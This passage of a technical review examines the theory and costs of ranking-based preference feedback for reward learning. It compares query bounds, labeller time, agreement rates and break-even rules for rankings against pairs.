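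$$\text{gap}\ \approx\ \frac{d}{\sqrt{kT}} .$$

If the sets vary in size, 1/k becomes the average of 1/|S| over the rounds. Both losses give the same leading term, which does not contain the factor e^B. The same bound holds for the worst prompt, instead of an average one, if the learner can choose which prompts to send.

### From a gap to a number of queries

Setting the leading term equal to ε and solving for T gives

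$$T\approx\frac{d^2}{k\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the size of the set halves the number of queries but leaves the number of answers read, kT, at d²/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, at d = 100 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 500,000 queries with pairs, 250,000 with sets of four and 100,000 with sets of ten, and the labeller reads a million answers in every case. The guarantee therefore supports the claim that ranking larger sets takes fewer queries, but not that it takes less reading.

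The formula leaves out a second term, which is smaller only when T is very large. If κ = e^(−6B), this term is of order

$$\frac{d^2k^4}{\kappa T}\ \text{ (Plackett–Luce loss)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2}{\kappa T}\ \text{ (rank-breaking loss)} .$$

The theorems assume that B is at least 1, so 1/κ is at least 403. With the rank-breaking loss, the first term is larger only if the target gap is below about κ/k, which is 0.0006 for sets of four at B = 1. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the second term requires about 40 million queries, regardless of k. With the Plackett–Luce loss, the first term is larger only if the target gap is below about κ/k⁵, which is about 0.000002 for the same k and B. At larger targets, that guarantee gets worse as k grows, like the three earlier ones. Larger sets are therefore proven to help only at targets far smaller than most people would need, though the experiments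 show an advantage much sooner.

The rank-breaking theorem has two further conditions. The set size k must satisfy k² ≤ (2√6 + 12√3·B)·d, which allows sets of up to 11 at d = 5 and B = 1, and over 200 when d is in the thousands. The number of rounds T must also be at least e^(k²/d). This is easily met when d is large, but at d = 5 it requires about 148 rounds for sets of five and 485 million for sets of ten. The Plackett–Luce theorem requires only e^(k/d) rounds, or about 7 for sets of ten at d = 5.

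The proof also contains a term of order 1/√T that accounts for randomness in which prompts arrive. Larger sets don't reduce this term, but it stays below the leading term as long as k is less than d². The printed derivation of this term wrongly treats the final policy as independent of the training prompts. The step seems repairable by applying the same argument to the learner's uncertainty at the start of a round, because that uncertainty doesn't depend on later prompts.

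### How many queries are unavoidable

Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below order d/(k√T) when T is at least d²/(8k²). Guaranteeing a gap of ε therefore takes at least on the order of d²/(k²ε²) queries. The table compares this lower bound with the leading term of M-AUPO's guarantee at d = 100 and ε = 0.1, again without constants.

| Answers in each set (k) | M-AUPO's leading term | Lower bound | Ratio |
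|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 4 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The bounds differ by a factor of √k in the gap and k in the number of queries. The paper calls them "near-matching" in its abstract and says in its list of contributions that they match up to a factor of k. However, its discussion of the lower bound incorrectly states that this bound matches the rank-breaking guarantee when every set is full.

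If a method could reach the lower bound, larger sets would reduce both the number of queries and the amount of reading. Annotators would read 100,000 answers with sets of ten, compared with 500,000 with pairs.

The information in a ranking suggests that the lower bound is the loose one. By the earlier count for nearly equal answers, a full ranking of a hundred carries 13 times as much information as a full ranking of ten. For the same change, the upper bound implies a tenfold saving in queries, while the lower bound would allow a hundredfold one. A saving proportional to k² would require all the pairs derived from a ranking to be independent. Saha and Gopalan likewise found that, on fixed lists, ranking m places divides the number of queries by m, not m².

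The extra factor seems to come from the step in the proof that bounds, for each place in the ranking, how well the labeller's choice can distinguish two possible values of θ. The exact expression weights each remaining answer by its probability of being chosen, and these probabilities add up to one. The proof replaces every probability by 1, which inflates this upper bound by up to a factor of k. The lower bound uses an example in which all rewards lie within 1 of zero, so with r answers remaining, each has a probability of at most e²/r. Replacing each probability by e²/r instead of 1 appears to raise the lower bound to order d/√(kT), which would match M-AUPO apart from logarithms. This is a suggestion based on the printed proof, not a published theorem.

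### Tests with simulated labellers

Lee and colleagues compared M-AUPO with three other ways of choosing which answers to show: Uniform, Best&Ref and DopeWolfe. Uniform picks k answers at random. Best&Ref always shows two answers, the one with the highest estimated reward and a random one.

The main synthetic test had five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible answers, and ran for 200 rounds. With both losses, M-AUPO's gap fell as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10. Sizes 7 and 10 are well outside the range that the rank-breaking theorem covers.

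The other tests used 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets. TREC-DL has 100 candidate answers per prompt, and Nectar has seven. The features were 2,048 numbers from the language model Gemma-2B. A reward model based on another language model, Mistral-7B, supplied the true rewards and the rankings. Its scores may not be linear in Gemma's features, so these tests partly check what happens when the linear assumption holds only approximately.

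The table gives the gap at the end of each test, averaged over 20 runs for the synthetic data and 10 for the real datasets. Lee and colleagues rescaled the results for TREC-DL and Nectar, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Synthetic, Plackett–Luce loss (k = 5) | Synthetic, rank-breaking loss (k = 5) | TREC-DL (k = 3) | Nectar (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
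| Best&Ref (pairs) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Uniform is the fairest comparison because its labeller reads about as many answers as M-AUPO's. Choosing answers by uncertainty reduced the gap by half or more on the synthetic data, by 24 per cent on TREC-DL and by 19 per cent on Nectar. In the comparison with Best&Ref, the number of answers read also differs, since its labeller read 400 in the synthetic test and M-AUPO's read 1,000.

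DopeWolfe was at a disadvantage in most of these tests. It is designed for a single prompt and learns about each prompt separately, so 200 rounds over 100 prompts gave it about two queries per prompt. On TREC-DL it could also consider only 1,000 of the 161,700 possible sets of three. With a single prompt, DopeWolfe did slightly better than M-AUPO. Its gap also shrank as k grew, even though its published bound grows with k³. This is further evidence that the bound is loose.

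M-AUPO's advantage over Uniform was largest when most answers had features nearly unrelated to the reward, because random sets then contained little useful information. With sets of ten, M-AUPO ran 200 rounds in 1.3 seconds using the rank-breaking loss and 6.9 seconds using the Plackett–Luce loss, while DopeWolfe took 331 seconds.

M-AUPO didn't always show as many answers as the limit, k, allowed. On the synthetic data, with a limit of 50 and the rank-breaking loss, it showed 22 on average. On Nectar, with a limit of seven, it showed an average of 4.8. A large k may therefore save fewer queries than the formula with k suggests.

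The reported gap is an average over the policies from all rounds so far, so it includes early mistakes and doesn't show exactly how good the final policy is. The real-data tests drew prompts very unevenly, using an exponential distribution with rate 0.1 over the prompts' positions in the list. If that rate applies to the positions directly, the first prompt came up in nearly one round in ten, and 20,000 rounds would include, on average, less than one draw from beyond the first hundred. In that case, the tests provide little evidence about performance across 5,000 prompts.

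### Other reward functions and other labellers

In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) replace the linear reward with a general class of functions, though only for pairs. Their algorithm picks both options at once, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain difference between them. Many earlier bounds contain a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards and exceeds 22,000 when rewards can range from −5 to 5. They remove this constant from the leading term, as Lee and colleagues did for linear rewards, but it remains in a lower-order term. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Extending their analysis to rankings would show whether the saving from larger sets depends on linearity.

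A single θ also assumes that all labellers want the same thing. *MoPLEx* (2026) instead sorts rankings into groups and fits a separate Plackett–Luce model to each. The test used rankings of four responses, judged on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The full method predicted 75.0 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent without the Plackett–Luce models and 65.5 per cent without the mixture. The reported uncertainty on each figure is roughly three points, which is about the size of the first drop but clearly smaller than the second. On these data, allowing for different criteria improved the predictions more than using the Plackett–Luce model did.

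## What rankings cost the people and models who give them

In the theory, a ranking of ten answers counts as one query, the same as a comparison of two. Someone who pays labellers by the hour also needs to know how long each kind of query takes, and whether people still judge carefully when they reach the lower places in a ranking. Published timings for full rankings of language-model answers appear scarce, so most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons and similar tasks.

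### How long an answer takes

The time needed to compare a pair depends mainly on how much there is to read. In *HREF* (2024), annotators took about 180 seconds on average to compare two answers to an instruction, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used difficult questions and long answers, the average was 419 seconds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

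Once someone has read the answers, further questions take little extra time. Annotators in the text-span study who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per pair, 9 per cent longer than without the marking. This supports asking for rankings, since a labeller who has read four answers to find the best may be able to order the rest fairly quickly. A full ranking of four nearly equal answers is worth about 3.8 pairs, so it saves time if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one pair.

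*Contrastive ESA* (2026) measured how long annotators took to score one to four translations shown side by side. The average annotation time fell when the number rose from one to two, but did not fall further with three or four. If that average is per translation, as seems likely, a set of four took about twice as long as a set of two. Annotators disagreed least when they saw three at once. Six of them named the largest number they could handle, and their answers were two, two, three, three, three and four. The annotators only scored the translations, so ranking them might take longer.

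Best–worst scaling is a compromise between winner feedback and a full ranking. The labeller names the best and worst items in a small set, usually of four, which settles the order of five of the six pairs in a set that size (*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, 2017). In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), where the items were short phrases, each task took 30 to 40 seconds on average, and ranking 60 items took 326 tasks, or about 2.5 to 3 hours of work.

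*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) states that about 2N four-item tasks are enough for reliable scores on N items, compared with N² paired comparisons. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a learner doesn't have to ask about every pair. Merge sort, which uses earlier answers to choose each comparison, can order 60 items with fewer than 300 comparisons if the labeller makes no mistakes. Also, under Plackett–Luce, rank breaking can safely use only the three pairs from each four-item task that include the best item.

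Longer rankings can also lengthen each round. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), crowd workers sorted squares by size. The job took 0.3 hours with groups of five and more than an hour with groups of ten, and the researchers abandoned groups of twenty after several hours. The wait grew because fewer workers accepted the longer tasks, so these times don't measure how long the sorting itself took.

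Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared two feedback tools in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used each tool for 21 minutes. One tool showed pairs of robot videos, and the other let users explore all the videos and compare one group with another. The group tool produced 86.7 per cent more preferences and had a lower error rate (10.8 per cent against 12.8 per cent), but participants found it more demanding. The policies trained on its preferences earned 60.9 per cent more reward on average, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant.

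Each of the extra preferences from group comparisons was probably less useful than a preference from a pair. In simulations of six tasks with five runs each, group comparisons chosen by an algorithm did significantly worse than pairs with the same number of preferences. Simulated users who chose groups covering the whole range from bad to good behaviour did better than those who followed the algorithm, again with equal numbers of preferences.

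### How often labellers agree

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across formats, because two people who guess will agree half the time on a pair but only a quarter of the time on the best of four. If A is the agreement rate and c is the rate expected from guessing, a simple correction is

$$\frac{A-c}{1-c},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's tau, a common measure for rankings, is already on this scale when there are no ties. It is the share of pairs that two people order the same way minus the share they order differently.

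The table applies the correction to figures for pairs from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for the best of four from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and for rankings from *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024).

| Task | Who agreed | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
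| Better of two summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Best of four texts | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Best of four summaries | Researchers with labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ranking of three explanations | Two of the three annotators | 71% of pairs | 0.42 |
| Ranking of three explanations | All three annotators | not given | 0.17 |

Researchers agreed with each other about as well on the best of four as on pairs. Hired labellers agreed with researchers much less on the best of four than on pairs of summaries, where they matched 77 per cent of the time, or 0.54 after correcting for chance. But the two results come from separate projects with different labellers and instructions, so the gap may have little to do with the number of options.

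The evidence on rankings is especially weak. It comes from three annotators who each completed 104 tasks, and every task also included 24 ratings and a written reason, so fatigue may have lowered agreement. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) used only pairs, on the grounds that workers typically become less accurate when they compare many items at once. The table has too few figures to test this claim.

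Options that are close in quality are harder to compare reliably. In the summarisation study, the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs, while the most proficient agreed with them on about 85 per cent of the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

The evidence for choosing comparisons over scores is better. When people judged computer-generated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), comparing pairs took about six seconds less per page than rating and was more reliable (0.77 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect). Annotators making aesthetic judgements in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

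### Rankings from a vision-language model

A model doesn't get tired, so it might rank long lists more easily than a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images and text. Luna judged images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing a task. These judgements were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the robot's policy.

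After a warm-up, each run had 182 training steps with four queries per step, or 728 queries. Each query showed either two images to compare or a set of three, four or five to rank. The researchers fitted the same kind of ranking with both the Plackett–Luce loss and the rank-breaking loss. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over five random seeds. Where there are two results, the Plackett–Luce result is first.

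| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| Rankings of 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| Rankings of 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The rank-breaking loss had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference, 26 against 7 per cent on Button Press, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after.

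Longer rankings also gave no consistent advantage over pairs. If the images were nearly tied, 728 rankings of five would be equivalent to about 3,950 separate comparisons, more than five times as many as the pairwise runs used. On Drawer Open, pairs already did as well as the true reward, which left little room to improve, but that doesn't explain the other two tasks. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete order even when differences were subtle, so some places may have been guesses. The model may also have repeated the same mistakes, which more queries wouldn't average out. With only five seeds, a real advantage could easily have gone unnoticed, especially when results varied as much as on Door Close, where rankings of four with the Plackett–Luce loss gave success rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

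Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three images per step on Drawer Open. Mean success was 49 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for four pairs per step. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.093), but this doesn't show that one ranking can replace four pairs. A ranking of three nearly tied images carries only about as much information as 2.3 pairs, so the 182 rankings carried roughly 58 per cent as much as the 728 pairs.

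In a side test on Door Close, going from one to five rankings of three per step raised mean success from 25 to 62 per cent and the number of rankings from 182 to 910. The test had only three seeds, and nearly all of the gain came from the second, where success rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Success rose from 65 to 75 per cent on the first seed and stayed at 10 per cent on the third.

The side test used images from different stages of the task instead of random ones. On Drawer Open, with one ranking per step and three seeds, this change alone raised mean success from 27 to 93 per cent. As in the simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, the choice of what to compare seems to have mattered more than the number of preferences.

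All three tasks involved rigid objects in simulation. The researchers chose these tasks after trying various scenes and camera positions, because the models they tested struggled with complex views. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test on another task.

### How rankings go wrong

A general check is to ask some of the derived pairs again as separate questions. Under Plackett–Luce, a derived pair is as reliable as a separate comparison, so it should match a separate answer as often as two separate answers match each other. For drafts V and W, with odds of two to one, the expected match rate is five in nine. If derived pairs match less often, ranking probably adds errors of its own.

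One such error is carelessness in the middle places. A labeller may choose the best and worst carefully and fill in the rest quickly. In a ranking of nine, the seven middle places account for 21 of the 36 derived pairs, so more than half the pairs could be close to guesses. To detect this, the learner can estimate utilities from first places alone, then find the multiplier on those utilities that best explains the lower places. A multiplier near 1 suggests equal care throughout, and one near 0 suggests guessing. For example, if W should beat X to second place at odds of two to one once V has taken first, a multiplier of one half would reduce those odds to 1.4 to one.

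Labellers usually rank a language model's answers only once, so the learner can train a reward model on the winners and compare how well it predicts the higher and lower places. A low multiplier can mean that labellers were careless or that Plackett–Luce is the wrong model. If they were careless, the learner can drop the lower places and use the rest as a top-m ranking.

The order in which answers appear can also affect the ranking. If the learner shuffles four answers for every query, each screen position should win about 25 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 rankings, chance alone would rarely move a position's share by more than three percentage points, so a share of 30 per cent would be a clear warning of position bias. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of pairs in which an annotator chose option A ranged from 52.8 to 70.0 per cent. If the researchers assigned the label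 A at random, 70 per cent would point to a strong bias. Among equally good options, it would equal a utility bonus of 0.85, more than the difference between V and W. Shuffling stops such a bias from favouring particular answers, but it still adds noise to the rankings.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) takes pairs from each expert's ranking of three reports. These pairs can't reveal a cycle, because a single ranking can't contain one. To find cycles, the learner has to ask about the three pairs separately or show overlapping sets. Bradley–Terry noise alone makes separate comparisons of V, W and X form a cycle 18 per cent of the time, and the rate for any three options is at most 25 per cent. A clearly higher rate suggests that the labeller uses different criteria for different pairs.

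Misreading a prompt once can cause more wrong preferences in a ranking than in a pair. If the prompt asks for one sentence but the labeller overlooks this and prefers detailed answers, a pair gives one wrong preference, while a ranking of nine can reverse all 36. These errors add to the usual dependence between pairs derived from the same ranking, which already makes the variance look too small. The learner can look for such mistakes by having a second person rank the same answers. An exact reversal is much stronger evidence of a misreading in a long ranking than in a pair, since two people guessing would produce one only once in 24 rankings of four and once in 362,880 rankings of nine.

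*HREF* required annotators to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly before they could take part. Someone guessing would pass about one time in a hundred, but a careful person who passes can still misread a later prompt. Models need a different check because they may misread every query in the same way. For example, Katkuri and colleagues' Door Close prompt told the model to judge the door's angle and ignore the gripper's position. If a model overlooked that instruction, asking it again might not reveal the mistake, so a person should check a sample of its rankings.

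### Longer rankings or more prompts

With a fixed budget, a developer can ask for longer rankings or collect answers to more prompts. Song, Yu and colleagues compared the two in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024), using a public dataset of human preferences. They added two machine-written answers to each original pair and used a reward model to rank all four. They then fine-tuned language models on subsets of the data and scored the results with a second reward model.

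The first column below is the starting point, and each of the other two doubles the number of answers. PRO trains on the whole ranking, while supervised fine-tuning trains only on the best answer.

| Method and model | 12,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 55.3 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 54.5 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
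| Supervised, OPT-1.3B | 52.3 | 52.6 | 55.1 |
| Supervised, LLaMA-7B | 53.2 | 54.6 | 56.1 |

Longer rankings helped more than extra prompts in every row, but the supervised results suggest that the extra comparisons may not be the reason. Supervised fine-tuning trains only on the best answer in each ranking, yet it gained about as much as PRO. The best of four answers is usually better than the best of two, and that alone could explain most of the improvement. With 1,500 prompts instead of 12,000, PRO gained 4.6 points on the smaller model and supervised fine-tuning gained 2.1, so the ranking itself may help when data are scarce. A reward model doesn't learn to imitate the best answer, so it wouldn't benefit from a better one in the same way.

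*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models learned more from comparing answers to two different prompts than from comparing two answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the answers to each prompt were very similar, so that a longer ranking would mostly add near-ties. However, another reward model supplied the labels, and people may find it hard to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good recipe.

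*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied test sets for reward models, with a budget counted in pairwise comparisons. More answers per prompt made the test more useful when a system picks the best of several answers, but the benefit shrank quickly, and there was no significant advantage when the reward model guided reinforcement learning. For compute used during that training, the theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) favours new prompts when a prompt and an extra answer take the same amount of compute, and more answers per prompt when prompts take a lot of compute to process. Something similar may hold for human labellers when prompts are long.

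None of these studies uses human labels and a reward model to compare collecting rankings with adding prompts, so the best split between the two is still uncertain. A small trial with a developer's own prompts would be more informative, especially if it recorded how much the answers to each prompt differ.

### Budgets that only look equal

Any such comparison depends on what the budget counts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares preferences with ratings, for which a labeller watches one trajectory at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The budget counted trajectories for ratings and comparisons for preferences, so, as the researchers point out, a budget of 1,000 would mean watching 1,000 trajectories for ratings but 2,000 for pairwise preferences.

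The rating method learned significantly faster than all the alternatives in three of six simulated tasks and reached higher final returns in four. This result is more impressive because twice as many trajectories were examined for the preference methods. In a separate study, eight people found rating easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they didn't compare pairs, so we can't tell from this study which is easier.

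Studies that compare rankings with pairs at an equal number of queries usually favour rankings, because each ranking includes more items. In the robot-arm experiment, 728 queries gave the model 1,456 images to judge as pairs, but 3,640 as rankings of five. Song and colleagues instead kept the number of answers equal, so rankings of four required reading half as many prompts as pairs did.

Labelling the same number of pairs can take different amounts of work. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs whose predicted rewards are close, which people may well need longer to compare, but acknowledges that it counted every pair as equally costly. Of the comparisons described here, only the one by Kompatscher and colleagues gave human labellers the same number of minutes with each tool.

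## Comparing total counts and choosing a scheme

Fixing the target gap and looking at all four counts together helps in judging a claim that a scheme saves queries. The two tables below use the rates from earlier sections without their constants, so small differences between rows mean little. Each table assumes a different kind of labelling error, so rows are not comparable between tables.

### Counts at the same target gap

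The first table lists query counts for a smooth convex function of d = 32 variables and a labeller who never errs. The counts are in units of βD/ε, where β is the smoothness constant and D is the squared distance from the starting point to a minimizer. If β = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the actual counts are 100 times the entries.

| Scheme | Rounds | Queries | Derived pairs | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
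| Single pairs | 32 | 32 | 0 | 64 |
| Batches of 8 pairs | 4 | 32 | 0 | 64 |
| Winner of 8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Winner of 16 | 8 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| Full ranking of 8 | 8 | 8 | 224 | 64 |

In the last row, the learner shows four opposite pairs in one query and uses only the order within each pair. The other rows follow the rates that Saha and colleagues prove. Every scheme in the table makes the same progress from the same 32 signs, so the number of derived pairs does not measure how fast the learner advances.

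Batches are the best choice for someone who has to wait for each round. For someone who pays per query, the winner of 16 or the full ranking of 8 is better, and the ranking needs half as much reading. The table leaves out the comparison between each new point and the best so far, which adds one query and two items per round. Including it raises the reading to 128 items for single pairs, 72 for batches and 107 for the winner of 8, so single pairs no longer need less reading than winners of 8.

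The second table is for finding a near-best item among n = 100, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Plackett–Luce errors.

| Scheme | Rounds | Queries | Derived pairs | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7 | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Winner of 10 | 2 | 30,000 | 270,000 | 300,000 |
| Top 5 of 10 | 2 | 6,000 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 2 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 30,000 |

The query counts in the table are Saha and Gopalan's lower bounds. The round counts assume their algorithm Divide-and-Battle, a knockout between groups that needs somewhat more queries than the table shows. The learner can send all the queries for one stage of the knockout together. Groups of ten reduce a hundred items to one in two stages, while pairs take seven. Winner feedback from larger sets therefore reduces waiting here, although it doesn't reduce the number of queries and requires five times as much reading.

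The table leaves out the constants, so it understates the benefit of top-five rankings, which appear to take as much reading as pairs. When items are nearly tied, the top five of ten are worth 8.7 separate comparisons, so about 3,400 rankings would match 30,000 pairs with 57 per cent of the reading. The full counts for Trace-the-Best, which include all constants, give almost the same proportion (365,000 items against 657,000).

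In reward learning, rankings of ten take as much total reading as pairs, according to the leading term of Lee and colleagues' guarantee. At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the 100,000 rankings yield 4.5 million pairs.

### The break-even rule

A ranking takes longer than a pair, so fewer queries do not always mean less work. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the utilities of n nearly equal items from Q full rankings of k items each, spread evenly over the list. Hajek and colleagues prove a lower limit on the total squared error of any unbiased estimate, which is approximately

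$$\frac{n^2}{Q\,(k-H_k)},\qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k .$$

For pairs, k − H_k is ½, so the limit is 2n²/Q. (*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also finds that the error with pairs is of order n²/Q.) To reach the same limit, the learner needs 2(k − H_k) times as many pairs as rankings. If a pair takes time t₂ and a ranking takes time t_k, the rankings take less time in total when

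$$\frac{t_k}{t_2}<2(k-H_k).$$

The right-hand side is 2.3 for three items, 3.8 for four, 5.4 for five and 8.8 for seven. If the learner splits the rankings into equally weighted pairs, the limit falls to 3.6 for four items and 7.9 for seven.

To estimate the utilities of 100 items with a typical error of 0.2, for instance, the learner needs about 4,900 pairs or 1,280 rankings of four. At three minutes per pair, the pairs take 245 hours. The rankings take less time if each one takes under 11.5 minutes.

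Whether a ranking can meet the limit depends on how the labeller's time is split between reading and judging. A labeller who sorts four answers by comparing two at a time may need five judgments, more than the 3.8 pairs the ranking is worth. The saving therefore comes from reading each answer once instead of several times. If a judgment takes less than about three times as long as reading an answer, a ranking of four is still more efficient than separate pairs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), rating a caption took about ten seconds, and reading was a significant part of that.

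Winner feedback has a much lower limit, 2(1 − 1/k), or 1.5 for four items. Reading four answers takes twice as long as reading two, so asking for the best of four takes more total reading time than comparing pairs unless the answers share a long prompt. If judging takes no extra time, asking for the best of four saves time only when reading the prompt takes more than twice as long as reading one answer.

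The same reasoning applies to other ways of asking for more detail. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators who chose an answer and also marked passages produced an average of 10.4 training pairs per task, most of them artificial and based on the passages they disliked. The researchers calculate that this was more than nine times faster per pair than plain comparison. Those pairs come from the same two answers, so they are probably worth far fewer than 10.4 separate comparisons. But marking passages added only 9 per cent to the time per task, so it is worthwhile if it adds more than 9 per cent to the value of a plain comparison.

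### Correlated errors and unequal utilities

The rule already accounts for the overlap between pairs derived from one ranking under Plackett–Luce, but not for mistakes that affect several places in the ranking at once, such as a misread prompt. The order of the options shown to a language model can have a similar effect. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested models that rank items for recommender systems and found that reordering the same candidates could change the models' pairwise preferences.

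A standard correction for clustered data gives a rough idea of the damage. Let E be the worth of a ranking in separate pairs, and suppose the errors in those pairs have an extra correlation of ρ with one another. The ranking is then worth about

$$\frac{E}{1+(E-1)\rho}$$

pairs. The next table compares this value with the time that reading alone takes, as a multiple of the time for a pair.

| Items ranked | Break-even, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Reading alone |
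|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

At ρ = 0.3, rankings of five and seven items are worse than pairs even if the labeller orders the items instantly. Rankings of three and four items may still be worthwhile, but only by a small margin. A ranking of any length is worth at most 1/ρ pairs.

Without estimating ρ directly, the learner can resample whole rankings to find the actual variance of its estimates and compare it with the variance that the Plackett–Luce formula predicts. If the actual variance is 1.5 times the predicted variance, the limit for four items falls from 3.8 to 2.6. This check does not detect a bias that is the same in every ranking, such as a constant preference for long answers. With such a bias, more queries of either kind would only make the learner more confident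 in the wrong result.

Unequal utilities can raise or lower the limit, depending on which pairs the learner would otherwise ask about. In the general formula from Hajek and colleagues, the total information in one choice is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of choosing each item. For the five drafts V to Z, a full ranking provides 2.10 units of information, while a randomly chosen pair provides 0.32 on average. The ranking therefore provides as much information as 6.5 random pairs, compared with 5.4 if the drafts were equally good.

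A learner that already knows the rough order can avoid lopsided comparisons such as V against Z and ask only about neighbours in that order. Each of those comparisons carries 0.44 units, so the same ranking is equivalent to only 4.7 of them. The total is a crude measure when items differ, because it ignores which utilities the learner needs most, but it shows that a ranking has to be quicker to compete with well-chosen pairs.

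### A procedure for choosing

1. **Name the scarce resource.** It may be waiting time, labelling time, money or the number of prompts. Calls to a model are not always the same as queries. Katkuri and colleagues also tested RL-VLM-F, a pairwise method that makes one call to analyse two images and another to choose between them. It made 1,456 calls for 728 pairs, but its success rates on the three tasks (92, 39 and 28 per cent) were no better overall than those of single-call pairs.

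2. **Test the noise model on a pilot.** Ask about 50 people to compare an obviously unequal pair and another 50 to compare a close one. With a fixed error rate, the majority would be about equally large for both pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, V would beat Z 94 per cent of the time and W only 67 per cent of the time, a difference that 50 answers each should usually reveal. Then check whether people agree on the best of a larger set as often as on the better of two. Time some pairs and rankings as well. If times vary as much as they did in *HREF*, 30 of each format will give the ratio to within about 11 per cent (one standard error).

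3. **Choose the scheme.** If waiting is the problem, send queries in batches. If labelling time or money is the problem, use full rankings when the measured ratio is below the break-even limit and pairs when it is above. Winner feedback makes sense if the pilot shows that larger sets are no harder to judge, or if most of the time goes into reading a shared prompt. If labellers are careful only about the top places, a top-m ranking is safer than a full one.

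4. **Set the batch size or ranking length.** Suppose there are L labellers, a pair takes t minutes, and each round adds a delay of w minutes. In a batch of B pairs, the time per comparison is about w/B + t/L, as long as B is at least L. Larger batches reduce only the first term, so there is little reason to continue once it is well below the second. In continuous problems with few labelling errors, B should also stay below about d. For rankings, divide the worth of each length by its measured time and choose the length with the highest result.

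5. **Check the saving against a pairwise control.** Give both schemes the same amount of the scarce resource and compare the final gaps.

The pairwise control should be a strong one, because a weak control exaggerates the advantage of rankings. In simulations for *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), a ranking scheme used 1,500 calls and reached a correlation of 0.93 with the true order. The basic pairwise scheme used eight times as many calls (12,000) and reached 0.92. A better pairwise scheme, which stopped comparing some of the items partway through, used about three times as many calls as the ranking scheme (4,759) and reached a slightly lower 0.89.

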